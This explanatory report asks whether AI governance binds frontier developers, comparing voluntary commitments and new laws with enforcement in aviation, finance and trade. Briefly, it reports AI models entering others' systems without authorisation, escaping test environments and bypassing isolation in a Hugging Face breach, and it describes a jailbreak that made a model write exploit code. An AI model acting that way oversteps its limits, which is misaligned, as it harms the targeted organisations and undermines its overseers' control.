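# Is AI Governance Binding? Enforcement, Funding and Exclusion Compared with Aviation, Finance and Trade

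## What makes a rule binding

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, agreements and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the frontier developers that train them. In older fields of regulation, an authority can ground an aircraft, close a bank or shut a country out of a market. Comparable enforcement against a frontier developer, or the state behind it, would require somebody to detect breaches and impose consequences that the offender cannot refuse.

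As of December 2026, AI governance is binding in places. Some binding law exists, most of it in force only since 2025 or 2026, but most of the restraint on frontier developers still comes from their own promises. Schiff's *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026) finds that individual companies and voluntary initiatives lead a substantial portion of the field. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the legal and policy texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, and recorded each provision on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in the sample requires developers to evaluate their models. The count is crude because it gives a paragraph in a national strategy the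 same weight as an article of the EU's AI Act. It also leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the frontier models.

### Kinds of rule

A principle states an aim and leaves others to decide how to apply it. The AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are typical. The United States, Brazil, Turkey and EU member states have all signed up to them, but Schiff points out that their priorities and regulations differ widely. A voluntary commitment is more definite. It is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. AI companies made such promises at the US government's prompting in July 2023. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes this event in its policy timeline.

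Under self-regulation, an industry writes, checks and enforces its own rules. The nearest example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023, though it is a loose example because membership is voluntary. Under supervised self-regulation, membership is compulsory, and a public agency approves the rules and can overrule the industry body. American stockbrokers are regulated this way. Firms that sell securities to the public must generally belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whose rules need the approval of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

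A statute, such as California's 2025 SB 53 on frontier models, is a law that a legislature passes and that courts and public agencies enforce. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and it usually reaches companies only through those states' own laws. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basis of modern civil aviation, works this way.

The legal form of a rule is a poor guide to its force. AI already has a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, but Schiff groups it with the OECD's principles as an agreement mainly about general principles. Conversely, *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international bodies, credits informal norms with some force of their own, though it says they are harder to enforce than hard law.

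Some rules combine voluntary and compulsory parts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet statutory duties. Some American state laws require a developer to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The developer must publish the framework but decides much of its content.

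### The AI laws so far

Five laws or sets of rules make up the core of binding AI law for frontier developers:

- **China:** the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023, by Microsoft's timeline.
- **European Union:** the AI Act's bans on certain practices began to apply in February 2025 and its duties for providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, as Lawfare sets out.
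- **California:** SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.
- **New York:** the governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- **Illinois:** the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as reported in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

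Two of the five therefore bind nobody yet. Illinois will be the first American state to require independent safety audits, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit duty and the duty to keep a safety framework both start on January 1, 2028.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties from August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, did not gain its enforcement powers until August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. National authorities share responsibility for enforcing the Act's bans and transparency rules. The Commission concedes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and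 new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement will depend on member states giving those authorities adequate resources.

All three American laws are state laws. At the federal level, Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 directed agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless argues that the three states have set a national standard in practice, because their requirements largely match and a developer of advanced models will want to operate in all three. This is plausible for companies that sell across the country, but it doesn't address how strictly any of the states will enforce its law.

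Legislators must also decide whom the laws cover, and they have used training computation, company revenue and tested capability to do so. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Schwab and colleagues borrow this threshold when deciding which countries host a frontier developer.

### Aviation, finance and trade

Aviation standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency which was established by the Chicago Convention and now serves 193 countries. ICAO describes applying them as each state's "sovereign regulatory responsibility". In the United States, this is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Congress created in 1958. According to the FAA's *What we do*, the agency issues and enforces the rules for making, operating and maintaining aircraft, and certifies pilots and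 airports. Schiff ranks aviation among the most robustly enforced regimes, but notes that the quality of enforcement varies by country.

In finance, national supervisors license and inspect banks and can close them. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets common standards for keeping banks sound. Under its *Charter*, members decide by consensus, undertake to write the standards into domestic rules by an agreed deadline, and submit to reviews of whether they have done so. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments founded in 1989, does similar work against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Under its *Mandate* (2019), members commit to carry out FATF's Recommendations and to let other members examine them and publish the results. By FATF's count, more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations, and it publicly lists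 countries that fall short.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995, replacing a 1947 agreement that had lowered tariffs for decades without a strong organisation to enforce it. Its 166 members account for 98 percent of international trade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the World Trade Organization?*. Members negotiate the rules and bring complaints against one another. If a member loses a case and does not comply, the WTO can authorise the member that complained to retaliate with trade sanctions, usually higher tariffs. However, the appeals stage has had no judges since 2020.

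None of these international bodies has a police force, and their formal powers are weak. ICAO cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route, according to *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*. UNRIC, the UN's information office, published that page in May 2021, days after Belarus had reportedly diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk, where an opposition journalist had to leave the plane. ICAO said it was "strongly concerned" and called an urgent meeting of its council. European Union leaders made the more serious threat, announcing economic sanctions and plans to ban Belarusian airlines from European airspace and airports.

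The same holds in finance, where the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force, and the FATF mandate disclaims any intention "to create any legal rights or obligations". On trade, observers disagree about how to describe the same facts. The Cato Institute's *WTO Report Card II* argues that the WTO "wields no power of enforcement", because all it can do is approve a complaining member's request to impose sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations credits the WTO with the power to hold countries to account and reports that governments comply with its rulings nearly 90 percent of the time. Both can be right, because members impose the sanctions themselves, but a ruling makes it easier for them to do so without starting a trade war.

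So lacking a world regulator sets AI apart from these regimes less than one might expect. Aviation has national authorities that turn a common standard into domestic law and can stop a company that ignores it, and AI mostly lacks these. Schiff finds that international AI governance looks more like climate policy, with shared goals and wide discretion for each country. Most countries have missed their climate targets, which Schiff attributes to the lack of enforcement mechanisms and the freedom to withdraw.

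### When breaking a rule pays

Defection means breaking or leaving a shared rule because doing so pays better than keeping it. A frontier developer can be tempted whatever its rivals do. If they keep to a rule that slows everyone down, breaking it buys a lead, and if they break it, keeping it costs customers. A simple inequality shows what it takes to remove the temptation. A firm complies when

G < p × (S + X)

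where G is its gain from the breach, p is the chance that an authority catches and punishes it, S is the penalty, and X is the loss from exclusion. Exclusion means cutting a firm or country off from a market, network or input that it needs, because it does not meet the rules.

In a hypothetical case, a developer would gain $200 million by skipping the safety tests that a statute requires and releasing its model three months early. The regulator notices half of all such breaches and penalizes half of those it notices, so p is 0.25. If the fine is $300 million, the developer's expected loss is 0.25 × 300, or $75 million, so skipping the tests is still profitable even though the fine is larger than the gain. If the penalty also includes a year's exclusion from a large market, at a cost of $1 billion, the expected loss rises to 0.25 × (300 + 1,000), or $325 million, and the developer runs the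 tests.

Rearranging the inequality shows that complying is worthwhile when p is larger than G / (S + X). If the fine is the only penalty, the regulator has to catch and punish more than two in three breaches, but adding exclusion lowers that to about 15 percent. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for patchy inspection, within limits.

One of those limits is that a threat deters a company only if the company believes it. The calculation above assumes that every fine is followed by exclusion, but a government that relies on a company's models may well fine the company without excluding it. If the chance of a fine stays at 25 percent but the chance of exclusion is only 5 percent, the expected loss is $75 million plus $50 million. That is less than the gain, so the deterrent fails even though the law has not changed.

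Real firms also respond to things outside this calculation. They care about their reputation, their staff may refuse to cut corners, and some executives would follow a sensible rule for its own sake. Other factors make compliance less likely, such as penalties that arrive years after the profit. The calculation is much the same for a state, with retaliatory tariffs in place of the fine and lost access to foreign markets or banks as X.

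Inspection without consequences achieves little, because a higher p hardly matters in the inequality when S and X are both close to zero. Schiff reports that scholars of regulation commonly believe monitoring fails without sufficient incentives or punishments. Present arrangements for AI have this weakness, since Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body set up to evaluate models in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had no power to act on its findings.

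There is still a case for lighter rules, which Schiff sets out. Enforcement is expensive, it can slow useful work without providing the intended protection, and companies know their own systems better than a visiting inspector does. This case is strongest where G is small, because a company that would lose customers by selling an unsafe product needs little outside pressure. It is much weaker where the harm falls on people who are not customers, or where being first to market is very valuable.

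We can then ask the same five questions about any regime, in AI or elsewhere. Who must approve a product before it reaches the market, so that a breach is visible before it does harm? Who looks for breaches afterwards, and with what access? What does the violator lose? Who pays for oversight, which determines how many inspectors there are and whom they depend on? Whom can the authorities exclude, and from what?

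## What AI companies have promised, and whether they kept it

AI companies have made three main sets of joint promises to governments: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again on September 29, 2026. None includes a penalty for breaking the promises or puts a public body in charge of checking whether companies keep them. S and X in the inequality above are therefore close to zero, and companies have little reason to keep their promises beyond their reputations and pressure from their own staff.

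### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden-Harris Administration's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises. The first seven companies to sign it were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Some of the promises are specific enough to check. The companies agreed to red-team every major release, which means having their own staff and independent experts attack the model to find out what harm it can do. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, hack, or copy itself. The companies also agreed to restrict access to unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on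 every significant new model. Other promises, such as supporting the development of AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change, are so vague that a company could hardly break them.

Promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. The text doesn't specify whether "current" means July 2023 or the time of each new release, and nobody has the job of deciding. If it means July 2023, the promises cover almost every important model since then. If the frontier moves, they cover only a new leader, and a company in second place could release a dangerous model without breaking its word.

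A small dispute in 2025 had the same problem. In March, Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public without the usual safety report. According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), the company said this was because it considered the release experimental. It published a report the following month. Google itself decided whether an experimental release open to the public counted as "significant", a question that a regulator or a court would answer under a statute.

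The Biden administration called the 2023 promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, so by their own terms the promises still apply.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. The list was more international than the American one and included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

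The main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which it considered the risks from a model intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. On paper this goes further than anything in the 2023 text because it commits a company to give up a product, but each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but neither government took responsibility for judging the results.

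In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published frameworks. All twelve were among the twenty signatories at Seoul, and they include most of the leading American developers. METR listed no framework for the other eight signatories.

### The joint commitment of 2026

By September 2026, several AI company leaders were asking for more restraint than they had promised. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that development needed to slow down. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump stood in the way, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Two weeks later Trump invited the industry to the White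 House, and the meeting produced a voluntary document that did not include a slowdown. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though it is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. An order he signed the same day requires federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

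Six executives signed it along with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk. Reports differ only on which company Musk signed for. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists the social network X, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists SpaceXAI, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI. All three names belong to one group of companies, because xAI bought X in 2025 and SpaceX bought xAI in 2026. Within that group, xAI trains the frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign this time, and neither did any company from outside the United States.

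The text is about a page long and has four points.

**Internal controls.** Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This monitoring covers areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Each company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the only promise whose breach an outsider might notice, and three signatories had recently had such failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher,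 2026) reports that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed OpenAI's existing mechanism for isolating it from the web.

**Oversight staff.** An internal team must check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems found. The companies promise to "empower" this team but don't say whether it can stop a release, so staff could identify a danger and still be overruled. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

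**Outside audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator must assess whether the controls are working. This is the biggest advance on the 2023 commitments, in which the companies promised outside testing of their models but no outside check on their management. But each company appoints its own auditor, and the four points include no common standard for the audit. One possible standard is a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC drew up with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large firms, according to Deutscher. Some developers have since gone further by giving outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, standing access to the company.

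**Board committee.** A committee of independent directors must oversee the work, receive reports from the internal team and from internal and external auditors, and make sure problems get fixed. Such a committee can be a real check where directors can dismiss the chief executive, but it is a weaker one at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. The auditors report to the board, so none of the four points gives the public or a regulator a right to read their findings.

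The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They were vaguer about legislation than in 2023, accepting only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump still opposes federal legislation on the subject, and Congress is deadlocked.

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that Trump told reporters the document was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The White House announced no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Asked about oversight, Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because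 the commission acts against companies that deceive the public, and a company that breaks a public safety promise may have done that.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reduces the terms to three instructions: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This slightly understates the value of the third and fourth points, which would help any company that lacks an outside auditor or an independent committee. But Deutscher notes that several of the practices were already in place at the signatories, and promising to continue those changes little.

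### How a safety framework works

The joint promises are short. The detail is in each developer's own safety framework, and most frameworks follow the same four steps.

The developer first sets a threshold, which is a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that capability. If the model reaches the threshold, or the tests cannot rule it out, the framework calls for particular safeguards. The company's leaders then decide whether those safeguards are good enough for the model to go ahead.

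Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic therefore released the model with tighter security against theft of the model's weights and filters to block dangerous answers. No American law required this at the time. A framework can therefore change what a company does, at least when the company can add safeguards and still release the model.

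The problem is that the same company writes the framework, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the framework. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Under the new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it can relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

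Anthropic's retreat was larger. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but it gave up that guarantee in early 2026. The company said it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Thomas argues that competition makes such retreats likely because a company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors who pay for the computing power for its next model.

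Anthropic's reason is a serious one. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the most capable models may come from less careful developers, and it is not obvious that anyone is safer. But this is also the ordinary temptation to defect, which was stronger because rivals were moving quickly.

California's SB 53 now limits this freedom somewhat. A large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes. It can still change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

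### Scoring the promises

The most direct study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They turned the eight promises of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen signatories on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little above half. The companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

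A company with excellent security could still score zero, because the study measured disclosure. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and the 2023 text didn't ask them to. A company could also score well by describing a safeguard that works badly, and the breach at Hugging Face shows that controls can fail.

The narrow scope of the promises also makes the average harder to interpret. Signatories such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce are not known for training models beyond the frontier, so some of the promises may hardly have applied to them. The differences between companies are therefore more informative than the average. All sixteen companies made the same promises, but some gave the public a good deal of evidence that they had kept them while others gave almost none, and the arrangement treated both groups the same.

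The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, assesses companies' safety practices more broadly. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies from A to F, using evidence the institute gathered on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers, were all in the D range. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or surpasses human abilities.

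The index's experts used their own view of good practice to grade companies, and the institute has long wanted stricter rules, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Still, the ranking broadly fits the other evidence. The companies that publish most about their safety work do best, but even they get their lowest scores on the problem they describe as most serious.

Together with the cases above, these scores roughly suggest that companies tend to keep promises that take a few weeks or some staff time, such as testing a model before release or publishing a report on it. But a developer that stops could lose its place in the market, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop.

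### The case for promises

Voluntary measures have a clear advantage in speed. The first White House commitments came eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The EU, which moved faster than most governments, could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until three years after that. Companies can also revise a promise when the science changes, and in 2023 they openly acknowledged that testing models for dangerous capabilities was an unsettled field. A statute that fixed the test methods of 2023 would have become outdated.

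The second argument is that companies know their own models best. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* accepts this and calls private participation indispensable, but adds that deciding which risks to accept is a question of values, which companies have no mandate to settle for everyone else. Companies also don't have all the relevant knowledge. OpenAI itself says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has things no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

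Some promises have turned into law, which is perhaps the strongest evidence in their favour. Developers began writing safety frameworks in 2023. In 2024 the Seoul signatories promised to publish them, and in 2025 California made publication compulsory for large frontier developers. New York and Illinois followed. Legislators could copy an existing practice, and companies found it hard to argue that it was impossible. OpenAI now presents the White House commitments as building blocks for a federal framework. That description isn't wrong, but it suits OpenAI, which would prefer a law that requires what it already does.

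Londono (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, defends the 2026 document along these lines. The article calls it in many ways a positive step and sees it as a path toward a standard of self-regulation for frontier AI, but concedes that other questions about governing the technology remain unanswered. Zuckerberg similarly told reporters after the meeting that "this is a start". Whether they are right depends largely on the standards the companies agreed to develop. Some in Washington had expected more. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA.

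Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, takes the opposite view. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which Brookings published in September 2026, he argues that AI labs need to make decisions in the public interest and that the industry's own rules are not enough to ensure they do. The following month, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the new document leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The text supports his objection, since each company decides what counts as a robust control, how much power its internal team has, and who audits it.

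Critics had made much the same complaint about the earlier promises. Tech Policy Press' *How to avoid repeating the self regulatory fallacy with AI* called AI safety without a watchdog or enforceable penalties "nothing more than a handshake agreement" and predicted that companies would break it. That prediction was too sweeping, because the best company in the 2025 study scored 83 percent. But the average was far lower, and no signatory faced an official penalty for falling short.

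*With AI we need both competition and safety*, an earlier Brookings essay by Wheeler and Blair Levin, proposes starting with an enforceable agreement on the same safety standards for every company. Without one, they expect some companies to cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. Uniform legal rules would also remove the companies' best excuse for dropping a promise, that their competitors have not made the same one. Anthropic gave that reason when it dropped its guarantee.

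## Permission to release a product, and the power to withdraw it

A new airliner cannot enter service until a public authority approves it as safe enough, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. In the United States and Europe, an AI developer may by default release a model unless a government finds both a reason and a legal power to stop it.

### How an aircraft gets permission to fly

In the United States, a new type of airliner needs a series of FAA approvals before it can carry passengers. The first is a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer and the FAA settle which of the published airworthiness standards apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for any feature the standards do not cover. The manufacturer must then show through calculations, ground tests and test flights that the design meets every requirement. Certifying the design of an entirely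 new airliner usually takes at least five years. The FAA lets the manufacturer's employees approve much of the work on its behalf, an arrangement that failed at Boeing with the 737 MAX.

The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires it to show that its quality system will reliably produce aircraft that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require. To get an operating certificate, which it needs before it can fly, the airline has to satisfy the FAA that it has the crews, maintenance, manuals and managers to operate safely.

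The FAA can suspend or revoke any of these certificates, and it can ground a whole fleet at once. On March 13, 2019, it prohibited flights by the 737 MAX 8 and 9, effective immediately, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. The FAA published the order and explained that evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking showed similarities between the two flights. In August 2020 it proposed requiring changes to the aircraft, including new flight-control software, and invited public comment. It lifted the order that November, and airlines could return each aircraft to service once they had made the required changes.

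A grounding can also be narrow. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded only the about 171 aircraft with that kind of panel and let each one fly again after a specified inspection.

The holder of a suspended or revoked certificate can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, and then to a federal court. In an emergency the FAA can make its decision effective immediately, but the holder then has 48 hours to ask the board to review whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that request within five days and on the whole appeal within sixty. Anyone with a substantial interest in a fleet-wide order like that of 2019 can challenge it directly in a federal appeals court.

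### Bank charters

The counterpart in finance is the bank charter, a licence to operate as a bank. In the United States, a bank gets its charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency. The founders must show that they have enough capital, competent managers and a credible business plan. Nearly all banks also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which makes its own assessment.

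Supervisors can withdraw a bank's licence, as the European Central Bank did with Malta's Pilatus Bank in 2018. American authorities more often close a failing bank and appoint the FDIC as receiver, to take it over and pay the insured depositors. Statute sets the grounds for doing so. When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets or less, its regulator generally has 90 days to appoint a receiver or justify another course. Regulators can also move much faster. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023, and California's regulator closed it the next day. A national bank has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the receiver.

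A bank charter covers the institution, not each product, so a bank doesn't need permission for every loan. Aviation regulators license both the company and the product. The distinction matters for AI because a rule about releasing models doesn't apply to a developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use, whereas a licence for the developer could cover internal use as well.

### Executive Order 14409

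The United States has neither kind of licence for AI. None of the three state laws on frontier models requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The federal government instead has Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

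Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order sets no limit on how long the model can stay with these partners, so the public may have to wait longer than the 30 days often given in news reports. The benchmark is also narrow, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

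Section 3(c) says that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Another clause, standard in executive orders, says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that takes part cannot sue under the order if the review overruns.

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director confirmed that the agency had a key role but did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework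 for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed the remaining unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the document on September 1. It explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that it had also asked for the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026) welcomed the quick response in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, but described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

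Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking ability would help people train models to pass it. But De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export-control rules have long combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds. A company selling encryption software could look up the key length at which the rules began to apply. An AI developer has no such figure for the NSA's benchmark, so it cannot tell before a training run whether the government will want to review the resulting model.

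### The order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took two frontier models off the market by other means. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

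Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

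It was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Earlier letters had typically concerned particular customers, but this one required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. It covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

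Under the letter's terms, Americans could keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the letter left no time to develop one, so within hours it had switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about what had happened. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could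 write the same exploit code.

Anthropic was defending its product, so its tests are not conclusive. But anyone with access to the models and the Amazon report could repeat them, and the government has published nothing comparable. If the tests are right, the order did little to improve security. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, argues that the government should have to show that a capability is not already available elsewhere before restricting an American model, because the restriction will otherwise just push users toward models that no American authority can shut down.

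### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is the department's regulations, which allow it to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, because the second concerns specific countries and the letter covered every foreign person.

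A harder question was whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends a question to Fable gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

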